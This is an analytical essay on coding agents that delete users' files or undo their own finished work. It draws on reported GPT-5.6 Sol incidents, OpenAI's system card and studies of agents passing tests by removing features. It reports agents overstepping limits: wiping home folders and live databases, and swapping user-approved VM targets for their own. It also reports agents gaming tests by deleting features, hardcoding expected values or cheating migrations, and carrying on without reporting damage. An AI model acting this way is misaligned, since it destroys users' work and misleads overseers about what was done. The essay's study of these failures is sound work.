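Sottiaux's description fits more than one sequence of commands. This is one possibility:

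```
HOME=/tmp/test-home pytest
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line changes `$HOME` only for that run of `pytest`. In the second line, `$HOME` again means the user's real home folder, so `rm` deletes that folder. The agent would have been right to delete the test folder, and it could have avoided the mistake by writing out `/tmp/test-home`.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the model "clears" the variable, which is misleading because emptying a variable deletes no files. The harm came from deleting the folder the variable pointed to.

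The command template in Sen's prompt would probably have prevented both accidents. It requires the agent to write out the path of each file in `./tmp/`, and it uses `rm -f`, which can't delete a folder such as `~/` or `$HOME`. But the template works only for single files, so an agent that needs to remove a temporary folder has to use `-r` and get the path right.

### An unrequested cleanup after a finished task

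One of the July complaints is similar in timing to an agent undoing its own result. According to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026), the developer Joey Kudish said the model completed his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested. It passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent (a second agent that carries out part of the work), which started deleting files from his home folder. Kudish recovered his files from backups.

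By his account, the lost files were again his own, and the task itself had succeeded. But handing cleanup to a subagent would also put deliverables at risk. The main agent has read the user's request and knows why it made each file, but a subagent given only a path and an instruction to clean up cannot tell whether the folder contains scratch files or a finished report.

Ticong describes two other complaints. The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac to an `rm -rf` command while using full-access mode. Bruno Lemos, a developer in Brazil, lost data from a live database, and his screenshot shows a message from the model that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" that cleared the tables. Developers often write such tests to empty the database so that each run starts from the same state. This is sensible on a test database with disposable data, but the agent ran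 the tests on the live one.

A vague request can cause trouble even when the user does want files deleted. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one person describes asking Codex to delete the unnecessary files in a project folder. Codex started deleting the whole `C:` drive, and the user noticed only when errors appeared for files that it had no permission to remove. The user estimates the loss at 700 GB, but nobody has verified the report. If it is accurate, Codex had to decide which files were unnecessary and where to look for them, and it got the location so wrong that nobody can judge how well it chose the files.

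Public complaints are a poor guide to how often each kind of deletion happens. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database. But a user who finds `report.csv` missing is more likely to ask the agent to make it again than to complain publicly.

### What OpenAI measured before the release

A week before Sottiaux's explanation, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results from a test of how well its models protect the user's data. While a model works on a coding task, the test adds changes and data from a simulated user, placed so that the model is likely to overwrite them. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.5 and the three sizes of GPT-5.6, of which Sol is the largest. Higher scores are better.

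| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the user's data alone | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Left the data alone and solved the task | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at protecting the data. OpenAI had added cautionary instructions to earlier models' prompts, both in this test and after release, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. This change may account for part of the drop. Because the test deliberately creates conflicts, the scores don't measure how often the models overwrite data in ordinary use. Like GPT-5.3-Codex's training against reverting a user's edits, the test concerns the user's data, not files the model itself produced.

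OpenAI also ran a more realistic test, in which GPT-5.5 and Sol each continued recorded coding sessions from inside the company with simulated tools. An automated monitor rated the next turn for misaligned behaviour. Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. It describes the absolute rates as low.

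OpenAI's explanation is that the model is too eager to complete the task and tends to assume it may do anything that nobody has clearly forbidden. The wording of cleanup instructions therefore matters. Sen explicitly forbids the agent to delete files it did not create. An agent with Sol's tendency, told only to "clean up when you finish", might assume it may delete any file.

One of OpenAI's examples shows this tendency in a cleanup. A user had approved the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). Sol did not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be lost. In the `$HOME` case, the agent meant to delete a temporary folder and mistyped or misused its name, whereas here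 it replaced the targets the user had named with its own.

### OpenAI's fixes

In July, Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would change Codex's standing instructions to the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. In the statement quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, he wrote that such deletions happened "extremely rarely" but should not happen even in full-access mode.

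Daily News' later summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, reports that OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as `HOME`, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (20 August 2026) agrees with Sottiaux that the model was at fault. It started a cleanup meant only for temporary folders and deleted real files in users' home folders.

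OpenAI's new instruction to Codex and Sen's rule are both meant to stop a cleanup command from deleting the wrong files. OpenAI's instruction forbids one risky way of naming a temporary folder but lets the agent put its scratch files anywhere. Sen's rule fixes both the folder and the form of the command, so it covers more kinds of mistake, including the stray `~/`. Neither includes a way for the agent to recognise a deliverable.

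OpenAI's technical safeguards would probably not save `report.csv` either. An agent needs write access to the project folder, so a sandbox normally lets it delete files there too. A check for high-risk commands should stop `rm -rf "$HOME"`, but it is unlikely to stop an agent from deleting one small file that it made a few minutes earlier. The added training could help if it also penalises a model for deleting its own finished work. If it penalises only the loss of files that existed before the task, the training adds no incentive to keep the report.

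## Can passing tests tell an agent what is safe to remove?

An agent that cannot tell from a file's name or owner whether the user wants it could remove the file, run the test suite, and keep the removal if every test still passes. Developers often clear out old code this way. A failure probably means the removal broke something the project checks, but passing tests don't rule out that the removed code did something useful that no test checks.

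The risk is greater when the agent starts from a failing test, because deleting the feature that causes the failure is often the quickest way to make the test pass.

### How deleting a feature makes a test pass

In the earlier invoice task, the user also wants to bill in a second currency. Suppose the program used to print "EUR" after every total, and the agent changes it to print the currency stored with each invoice. Older invoices have no stored currency, so an existing test that expects "1.00 EUR" gets "1.00 None" and fails. The agent can make the test pass either by making euros the default or by removing the new option.

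| Version of the program | Older euro test | Rounding test | Can the user bill in dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option as first written | fails | passes | yes |
| Option with euros as the default | passes | passes | yes |
| Option deleted | passes | passes | no |

The test results are the same in the last two rows because the project has no test for dollar invoices, which it could not produce until the agent added the option. Most of what an agent has just made has no test either, because the project's tests were written before it. Unless someone adds a test for the new feature, removing it won't cause a test to fail.

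Automatic program repair tools had this problem before coding agents did. They search for a small code change that makes a failing test suite pass. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the tests and "correct" if it also gives the program its intended behaviour. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (2026) reports that deleting a single statement was surprisingly common among the changes that made a suite pass. In one example, no test checked whether the code inside an `if` block worked.

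An agent could write the missing test itself, but such tests are often weak. The benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks them by breaking the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that applies rules to incoming mail. It chose a case in which the messages had already been seen, so the function should return 0, take no actions and leave two messages in the mailbox. When the benchmark replaced the whole body of the function with `return 0`, all three checks still passed, because a function that does nothing gives the same results. The reference tests failed on the broken function because they used rules that mark, move or delete messages.

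In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents develop features over several stages, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing self-test. A passing self-test is therefore weak evidence that a feature works, and no evidence about code the test never runs.

### Agents that removed a feature to clear a fault

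Several studies describe agents that got rid of a fault by removing the part of the program where it appeared. *kAgent* (2025), a study of an agent that repairs crashes in the Linux kernel, has a category for patches that stop the crash "at the expense of amputating functionality". In its example, the kernel reached a call that warns of an unexpected state. The agent deleted the warning and moved the error handling into the default branch of a `switch` statement, whereas the developers added a new case.

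*FreshBrew* (2025) tests agents on migrating projects to a newer version of Java. An agent could get a project to build by deleting the tests that fail, or a whole module it cannot repair. To prevent this, the benchmark rejects a migration if line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, falls by more than five percentage points. In an audit of 50 attempts, legitimate restructuring lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from cheating. Many other cheating attempts stayed within the limit.

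Coverage is the share of a project's lines that its tests run, so if the tests run 700 of 1,000 lines, coverage is 70%. Because coverage is a ratio, the limit works better against deleted tests than against deleted features.

- Deleting the tests for 80 of those lines lowers coverage to 62%, and the benchmark rejects the migration.
- Deleting a 100-line module that contains those 80 lines leaves 620 of 900, or 69%, which is within the limit.
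- Deleting a 100-line module that no test runs leaves 700 of 900, so coverage rises to 78%.

Agents can also pass tests without building what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), the user wanted a software library. Agents that had access to the tests while they worked put the values the tests looked for directly into a throwaway demo, and the library was unused or missing. These agents had no finished work to undo, but the tests would also have passed if the agents had built the library and then removed it.

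*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents remove a feature. It covers 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature and contained one to three planted faults. Most of the faults broke a project rule, such as a ban on data-handling code importing website code. The agent, a Claude model running in Claude Code, had to review the changes, fix any problems they introduced and keep its edits small. Three models each tried every pull request five times, for 125 runs per model.

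Wynter counted a run as a repair only if the fault was gone and every non-test file the pull request had added still contained code. If the fault was gone but one of those files was missing or empty, the run counted as a removed feature. So did a run that reverted a rename when the rename was the feature. The table shows how many of the 125 runs removed a feature.

| Model | Working alone | With a checker's findings | With findings and a deletion check |
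|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Fable, the largest of the three models, removed the feature in more than a third of its solo runs. A benchmark that checked only whether the fault was gone would have scored Fable at 80% and Sonnet at 72%, but their actual repair rates were 45% and 47%.

In the second and third columns, a commercial checker showed the agent where each fault was and what a repair should achieve. That information did little to stop Haiku and Sonnet from deleting features. Removals became rare only when the checker also reported missing files. The share of runs in which the fault disappeared hardly changed, so the agents mostly repaired features that they would otherwise have deleted, although some of the rewritten code did not compile.

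The deletion check detected only missing or empty files. In two of the Python pull requests, the fault was a forbidden import needed by a validator, which is code that rejects bad input. In 21 repairs, the agent deleted the validator but kept the file, and nothing else in the program performed the same check. The automatic scorer counted these runs as repairs, and Wynter found the deleted validators only by reading the changes.

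Wynter also gave the agents five correct pull requests, five times each. Working alone, Fable deleted the feature in 5 of those 25 runs, even though there was no fault to fix.

The agents in this study could not run tests, so they were following an instruction to fix problems rather than trying to make a test pass. They also had not written the features they deleted. The planted fault was usually in a newly added file, which made deletion easy and probably more frequent. Wynter's company sells the checker, which is more reason to doubt the checker's benefit than the results of agents that worked without it.

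### When deletion is the right answer

Keeping everything would also be a mistake, since some code is obsolete. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) studies models that keep code the developers deleted. In one pattern, the model added new logic for the reported bug instead of restructuring the code as the developers had. Of the 35 patches that did this, 74.3% passed the benchmark's tests. A test suite can therefore miss obsolete code that was kept as well as needed code that was removed.

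Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, built a benchmark in which the correct solution consists entirely of deletions. They made each of its 200 tasks from the history of a real Python project:

1. They compared the current version with an older one and collected code that the developers had since deleted.
2. They put that code back into the current version and changed nothing else.
3. They ran the tests and kept the result as a task if at least one test file that had passed now failed.

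The reference solution deletes exactly the restored code, on average 257 lines across about 16 files. The researchers told the agent that the project contained remnants of an older version and asked it to remove them without harming anything else. They also replaced the project's git history with a single commit so the agent could not look up which code was old.

They used three measures:

```
Resolved          = 1 if every test file passes at the end, otherwise 0
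Recovery          = failing test files that now pass / test files that failed at the start
                    (0 if any test file that passed at the start now fails)
Deletion coverage = lines that both the agent and the reference solution deleted
                    / lines that the reference solution deleted
```

If 40 test files fail at the start and the agent gets 30 of them to pass, its recovery is 0.75, but if even one test file that had passed now fails, its recovery is 0. Deletion coverage has no such penalty, so an agent that deleted the entire project would score 100%. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the test results.

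| Model | Resolved | Recovery | Deletion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, deleted about three quarters of the obsolete lines but solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Across all seven models, 1,201 runs failed. The agent deleted nothing in only 2.1% of those runs, and deleted at least nine tenths of the right lines in 12.4%. Agents usually deleted some code, but they often could not work out exactly which code to delete.

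In 113 of the tasks, some test files still passed at the start, so the researchers could check whether an agent broke them. Agents did so in 115 of the 791 runs on those tasks, or about 15%. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also got at least one failing test file to pass. An agent that watched only the failing tests would have seen progress while breaking something else. In the other 87 tasks, every test file failed at the start, so the tests could not reveal this kind of damage.

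### A test that confirmed the mistake

One of these runs shows how an agent's own test can hide a bad deletion. While working on explainshell, a program that explains shell commands, Kimi K3 deleted a method it had decided was obsolete, although the current version still needed it. The agent then wrote a test that checked whether the method was absent, and the test passed. One of the project's own test files, which called the method and had passed before, now failed.

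The agent's test could show only that the method had been deleted, not whether it was obsolete. The test was based on the agent's judgement that the method was obsolete, so it was only as reliable as that judgement. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* also uses tests that fail as long as a certain piece of code remains, but it uses the developers' patch to determine what should be removed.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake on Jedi, a code-completion library. The reference solution deleted an obsolete method for saving an object's state, but DeepSeek kept it and wrote a new method to restore that state.

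These results probably understate what agents can do with a full test suite. Yuan and colleagues hid every test file that passes on the current version, so an agent could run only the few remaining tests and any it wrote itself. With the hidden tests, Kimi K3 would have had a good chance of noticing its mistake. The benchmark mainly measures how well an agent can work out from the source code what a project still needs.

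The agents in RepoClean had not written any of this code. The obsolete parts came from the project's history, and the parts that agents wrongly deleted belonged to the current version. An agent cleaning up after its own task has a record of what it added and why, so it should find it easier to decide what to remove. RepoClean does not report how often agents delete their own results.

On 40 of the benchmark's tasks, Yuan and colleagues replaced the request for cleanup with a general request to repair the program. Across three models, the agents repaired roughly as many tests (recovery changed by −6 to +5 percentage points) but left much more of the old code in place (deletion coverage fell by 28 to 37 points). The wording of the request strongly affected how much they deleted, and the tests allowed both amounts.

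### Reverting a patch one block at a time

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Microsoft researchers Goel, Steenhoek and Hu studied whether agents change more code than a task requires. They applied the remove-and-retest method to finished patches from 7,660 successful runs of 18 models in the GitHub Copilot command-line harness. Of these runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages.

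The method has four steps:

1. Replay the agent's edits and record which step last changed each line.
2. Divide the final patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. A new file counts as one block.
3. Label the step that produced each block as debugging, fixing, revising or cleaning up. Simple rules settle the clear cases, and a language model labels the rest.
4. Restore the original lines of one block, leave the rest of the patch in place and run the benchmark's tests again. If the tests now fail, the block is needed.

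The researchers illustrate this with a function, `parse_date`, that crashes on empty text instead of returning nothing. Suppose the agent's patch has four blocks: a type check, a logging line, the fix and a renamed variable. Only reverting the fix makes a test fail, so one of the four blocks is needed.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average is low partly because more than half of the patches contained only one code block, which always counts as needed. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers' blocks.

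Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded code blocks came from debugging steps. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it produced another 11%. So in successful runs, agents nearly always removed their debug prints and scratch scripts before they finished. A harness that automatically cleared such leftovers would remove little of the unneeded code, because most of it is part of the fix.

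Goel and colleagues also examined what agents did after their own tests first passed. In 2,939 of the runs in which the agent kept editing, the code at that point already passed the benchmark's tests. The later edits changed source code in 208 of these runs and affected only tests, documentation or configuration in 1,472. In the remaining 1,259, the agent reversed all of its later edits and the fix survived.

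### What the unneeded code does

Removing a block may change what the program does even if every test still passes. For 3,559 of these blocks, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results. The model saw the bug report and the effect of reverting the block, but not the benchmark's tests or the developers' patch. The researchers then ran each script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developers' version.

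| How the developers' version behaved | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| Like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed, or unlike either | 8.5% |
| The scripts found no difference between the versions | 11.5% |

Reverting the block changed the program's behaviour in 89% of cases (the first three rows). One typical change was in whether the program raised an error on inputs similar to those in the bug report.

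The first row matters most for cleanup. In more than a third of cases, the block did something the project's developers had also chosen to do, and no test checked for it. An agent that relied on the tests would have deleted these blocks as surplus.

The second row is the best evidence of real excess, since the developers solved the problem without that behaviour. But their patch only approximates what a user wants, because a user may be glad of an extra check that the developers didn't think of.

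The standard also determines whether agents or developers appear to write less unneeded code. Judged by the tests alone, agents' patches contained slightly less of it than developers' patches. When the researchers counted a block as needed if the developers' version behaved the same way, the unneeded share of the developers' blocks fell from 33% to 3%, and the agents' share was higher than the developers'. This second standard favours the developers because it uses their patch as the model answer.

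### How many of the right blocks does pruning remove?

Goel and colleagues also tried pruning patches with only the tests that an agent can see, namely its own tests and the existing tests in the repository. The procedure reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if everything still passes. Two numbers describe how well this works:

```
precision = unneeded blocks removed / all blocks removed
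recall    = unneeded blocks removed / all unneeded blocks
```

An agent that removes only one block, which was in fact unneeded, has 100% precision but very low recall. An agent that removes everything has 100% recall, and its precision is the share of the patch that was unneeded.

The researchers could apply the procedure to 2,495 of the SWE-bench patches, and it removed 863 code blocks. By the stricter standard, about 400 of those were unneeded, a precision of 46%. The patches contained about 594 unneeded blocks in total, so the recall was 67%. Most of the needed blocks that the procedure removed did something that neither the agent's tests nor the repository's tests checked.

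They compared this with a self-audit. The model saw the bug report and its own complete patch, and had to justify each block or remove it. When the original model was unavailable, a closely related one did the audit.

| Method | Blocks removed | Precision | Recall | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository's tests only | 1,220 | 22% | 45% | 80% |
| Agent's own tests only | 997 | 40% | 67% | 87% |
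| Both sets of tests | 863 | 46% | 67% | 89% |
| Self-audit | 1,238 | 66% | 36% | 98% |
| Both sets of tests and the audit agree | 229 | 68% | 27% | 98% |

Small differences in the last column mean little, because the self-audit covers 6,345 patches, many more than the other methods, and the checks used for that column vary slightly between rows.

The repository's existing tests were the worst guide to what the agent could safely remove. They were written before the fix, so most of them don't test the new behaviour, while the agent's own tests cover at least part of what it has just added.

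The 89% in the third row makes pruning look safer than it is. The procedure never removes a patch's last remaining code block, so it could not shorten the 1,468 of 2,495 patches that had only one. All the damage must therefore be in the other 1,027. If 11% of the 2,495 patches stopped working, that is roughly 270, or about a quarter of those the procedure could shorten.

The self-audit removed fewer needed blocks because the model could compare each block with the bug report. Among blocks that could be removed without failing a test, it dropped 40.5% of those that the developers' version did without, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour the developers' version shared. The model could partly tell apart wanted and unwanted behaviour that the tests did not distinguish, but it still missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code.

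Neither the tests nor the audit is accurate enough for an agent to delete things on its own when a mistake would do serious harm. Even when the two agreed, they were right only about two times in three, while deleting a file like `report.csv` requires 99% certainty.

### Code that no test needs but the user wants

Suppose an agent has finished the invoice task, and the currency option works and defaults to euros. The agent then applies the remove-and-retest method to everything it changed. The tests check the rounding and the euro total.

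| Change | Does a test fail without it? | Did the user ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding at the end of the sum | yes | yes |
| Debug print | no | no |
| Currency option | no | yes |
| `report.csv` | no | yes |

The method would keep the fix and remove the other three changes, two of which the user had asked for. Better tests would help with the currency option, but projects rarely test whether a one-off report exists. The user's request for `report.csv` is the only evidence that the file should stay.

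The over-editing study cannot show how often agents make this mistake with their own work. It includes only runs that ended with a working fix, so it leaves out every run in which the agent found a fix and lost it. It also examines only the final patch, so it misses any useful test or extra option that an agent wrote and then deleted before finishing. The patches contain almost no debugging leftovers, which shows that agents clean up thoroughly, but not whether they also delete things the user would have kept. Some of the 1,259 runs in which the later edits cancelled out may include such losses, but Goel and colleagues did not classify what the agents had undone.

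## What separates legitimate cleanup from undoing the result?

An agent cleaning up should remove anything that served only to produce the result, and keep whatever the user asked for or needs for the purpose behind the request. To tell these apart, the agent has to judge what the user wanted, which neither the file system nor the test suite records. Simpler rules avoid this judgement, but each fails in ordinary cases.

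### Three rules that ignore what the user wanted

Suppose the user in the invoice task also asked for the currency option and, while the agent was working, corrected a typo in a comment. The table shows what would happen to each change under four possible rules.

| | The user wants it | "Remove only what you made" | "Remove what no test needs" | "Return to the starting state" | "Remove what only served the work" |
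|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `repro.py` | no | may go | goes | goes | goes |
| Rounding fix | yes | may go | stays | goes | stays |
| `report.csv` | yes | may go | goes | goes | stays |
| Currency option | yes | may go | goes | goes | stays |
| User's typo correction | yes | stays | goes | goes | stays |

The rule "Remove only what you made" protects the user's typo correction but lets the agent delete everything it has just produced, including `report.csv`. It limits cleanup without identifying what should be removed. Authorship can also be unclear, as with `invoice.py`, which the user wrote and the agent edited, or when a test run creates cache folders that neither of them meant to make.

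Agents don't always stay within this limit either. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. The researchers counted 50 reports in which the model went beyond the task's scope. Because people post such reports when something has gone wrong, the count doesn't show how often agents overstep.

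An agent that follows the rule "remove what no test needs" will delete the currency option, because the project has no test for it. In the over-editing study, more than a third of the blocks that could be removed without failing a test did something the project's developers had also chosen to do. The user may not notice such a loss. Zhong and colleagues point out that deleted code is easy to overlook when an error message disappears with it.

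An agent that follows the instruction "return to the starting state" undoes its own fix. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested a milder version, which rewarded the agent for staying *able* to return to the starting state. This worked when the task required nothing irreversible, but otherwise it had the same weakness as the unreachability penalty in their earlier box experiment. When the agent had to collect coins that vanished on pickup, it lost the reward whatever else it did, and it pushed the boxes in its way to places where it could not move them back.

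A rule that the folder must look as it did before is just as crude. When the task requires changes to the folder, the rule forbids those along with the careless ones, so it suits only tasks that are meant to change nothing.

### Removing what only served the work

The fourth rule classifies every row of the table correctly. It is based on Lindner and colleagues' distinction between effects that are instrumental to a task and consequences of completing it. But it works here only because the table already specifies what the user wants, and under a different request `repro.py` would be the deliverable.

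The rule is also hard to apply to things that served only the work but turn out to be useful later. *DeliverBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional projects with several stages, describes a Claude agent that scored zero on the second stage of a forensic accounting project because it had not submitted a required workbook. During the third stage, the agent noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it from parsing results it had kept. It finished with a score of 84.1, the highest of the seven agents on that project. Had it deleted the parsing results as scratch, it would have had to parse the source material again. One project can't show how much keeping such material helps in general.

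Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, argue for keeping intermediate documents whenever people will revise the work. In their example, a system writes a memo on expanding medical care by phone and video, first producing summaries of the evidence, a table of claims, a list of criteria and a plan. After the first draft, someone adds the requirement that the change must not increase the budget in its first year. If the system has kept the intermediate documents, it can revise the criteria, rebuild the plan and the memo, and leave the evidence summaries alone. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct those documents from the finished memo. The paper comes from a company, ThruWire, and provides no measurements to support the argument.

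Keeping everything also causes problems, because the next agent or developer must work out which files matter. AZ Computer Guru's *TEMP GRADUATION*, a set of instructions for agents, warns against both deleting the temporary folder without a review and moving all of it into permanent storage. The review lists scripts mentioned in earlier session logs, a sensible sign that somebody may need them again.

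So "only served the work" should mean that the work is over and nobody is likely to resume it. Krakovna and colleagues base their 2020 method on a similar idea, that side effects matter because people may later want other tasks done in the same place.

### What users expect an agent to leave behind

*From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) collected the agent rule files of 91 projects at a large technology company. A rule file contains standing instructions that the harness adds to each user prompt. Many of the rules tell the agent to keep to the request and leave everything else alone. Others cite the "Boy Scout Rule" (leave code cleaner than you found it). An agent that finds an obsolete function next to the code it is fixing cannot follow both rules.

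Some users also want files that look like leftovers. One rule in the study requires the agent to update `lessons_learned.md` at the end of every task. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) contains a task brief whose deliverables include the execution plan with numbered revisions, a log of assumptions and repairs, runtime logs, and checkpoints. In the invoice task, an agent could reasonably treat most of these as scratch files.

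SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene* says to remove temporary files, debug prints, commented-out code and unused imports after a task. It also says to confirm that the cleanup has not hidden a real failure or removed an important signal.

These sources suggest that debug prints and temporary files are safe to delete, while whether to delete notes, logs and nearby old code depends on the project. The sources record what people asked for in advance. No known study has asked users, after an agent finished, which deleted files they wanted to keep.

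### A working test

Five questions combine the useful parts of the four rules. They are a proposal, and nobody has measured whether agents that apply them lose less work.

1. Is the effect part of what the user asked for, or the reason for asking?
2. Did the thing serve only as a means, and is the work that needed it over?
3. Did the agent make it?
4. Does every part of the request that held before the removal still hold afterwards?
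5. Can someone reverse the removal, and did the agent report it?

The agent may remove something if the answer to question 1 is no and the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are yes. If the user explicitly asks the agent to delete a file, that is sufficient, no matter who made the file. Question 5 determines how sure the agent needs to be.

Question 1 covers the reason for a request because people rarely spell out everything they want. Someone who asks for a rounding fix wants correct invoices, so the job isn't done if the fix is still in the code but the report shows the old totals. Under this wording, the agent still doesn't have to preserve every consequence of a task. Pollution wasn't the reason anyone asked for the power plant in the earlier example, so the agent may clean it up.

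For files, the harness can make the first question easier to answer. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a system in which the agent produces files in one step and declares the final deliverables in another, by listing their exact paths. Such a list would protect `report.csv`, but it would not distinguish the rounding fix from a debug print when both are in one file.

Question 4 resembles Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion to reward the simulated agent in every state where the vase is safe, instead of once when it leaves the belt. What counts is the state after cleanup, so the agent should check then. In the invoice task, a safe order would be:

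1. Delete the debug print.
2. Run `repro.py` again and confirm that the total is 1.00, because deleting the print was another edit to the repaired file.
3. Delete `repro.py`.
4. Confirm that `report.csv` exists and has the right totals, and that `git diff` still shows the rounding change.

Question 5 matters because lost files often can't be recovered. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was permanent, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Undoing a result doesn't count as cleanup just because it can be reversed, though. An agent that stashes a correct fix and tells the user has still failed to deliver the fix, even though the user can restore it with one command.

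An agent has to report its deletions where the user will see them. Sen tells KISS Sorcar's model that the user sees only the final summary, so a deletion mentioned only halfway through the task goes unreported. In one of their file-management tasks, Do and colleagues expect the agent to report the deleted files. But an agent can report only what it has noticed. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. It is therefore safer to compare lists of files from before and after the cleanup than to rely on the agent's account.

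### The test applied to eight cases

The agent made the thing in question in all eight cases, so question 3 never decides the result.

| Action | Part of the request or its reason? | Only a means, and finished with? | Does the request hold as well as before? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `repro.py` once the fix works | no | yes | yes | Cleanup |
| Revert a failed attempt and say so | no, it never worked | yes | yes, nothing is lost | Cleanup |
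| Revert a correct fix that breaks another feature | yes | no | no | Undoing, unless the user prefers it |
| Delete new regression tests | often part of the reason | no | yes, until the bug returns | Usually undoing |
| Restore the repository after an analysis-only task | no, the user wants the findings | yes | yes, if the findings survive | Cleanup |
| Stop a demo server the user meant to open | yes | no | no | Undoing |
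| Remove work for a part of the request that the user has withdrawn | not any more | yes | yes, under the new request | Cleanup, if nothing else needs it |
| Delete parsed data in the middle of a project | no | no, later stages may need it | yes, for now | Too early |

Reverting the failed attempt is legitimate because it produced no intended effect that could be lost. Reporting the attempt still matters because, after a silent revert, the folder looks as if the agent had never tried, and the user may assume that the task is done or suggest the same idea again.

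Whether the agent should stop a demo server when it finishes depends on how the user worded the request. If the user asked it to "check that the invoice page loads," the server was only needed for the check, and the agent should stop it afterwards. If the user said "let me see the invoice page," the running server is the deliverable, because the user cannot open the page without it. Leaving the server on does occupy memory and a network port, and the user may not know how to shut it down, so the agent can give the user the command that stops it along with its address.

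In the analysis-only task, a user asks why an invoice total is wrong and tells the agent to change nothing. The agent adds print statements and perhaps tries a fix to confirm its diagnosis. Leaving even a working fix in place would violate the user's instruction, and the user may want a different remedy. The agent can preserve the work by putting the patch in its answer and removing the change from the repository.

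The agent also needs to restore the state it found, which may differ from the last commit. If the user had uncommitted edits when the task began, `git checkout -- .` would tidy the working tree but destroy those edits.

### When a correct fix breaks something else

Suppose the billing program also has an export that rejects any invoice whose printed tax lines do not add up to the total. Before the fix, three lines of 0.33 gave a total of 0.99. The total is now 1.00, as the user asked, but the lines still add up to 0.99, so the export fails.

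The case for reverting is that the export used to work and other people may depend on it. The user wanted correct invoices, and an invoice that nobody can send is arguably worse than one that is wrong by a cent. An agent that keeps its fix no matter what else it breaks would be reading the request too literally.

But reverting brings back the error that the user asked the agent to remove. The agent doesn't know how often anyone uses the export, and the export's check may be out of date. The agent could also change that check, or add the missing cent to one of the printed lines.

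The agent should first try to make both the fix and the export work. If it can't, the better default depends on where the code is running. In a folder that the user will review before using it, the agent should leave the fix in place and tell the user that the export now fails. In a live system that is already rejecting invoices, it should save the fix in a commit, restore the old version and report both steps, because the damage grows while it waits for an answer.

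### New regression tests

A regression test checks that an old bug has not come back. An agent that fixes the rounding error may write one without being asked, and then has to decide whether to keep it.

There are fair arguments for deleting it. Every test is code somebody has to maintain, and Do and colleagues would count an unrequested test file as a fault. Many tests that agents write also aren't really tests. According to the abstract of *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), as given on OpenTrain, agents mostly use them to observe what the code does, and statements that print a value are much more common than checks that can fail.

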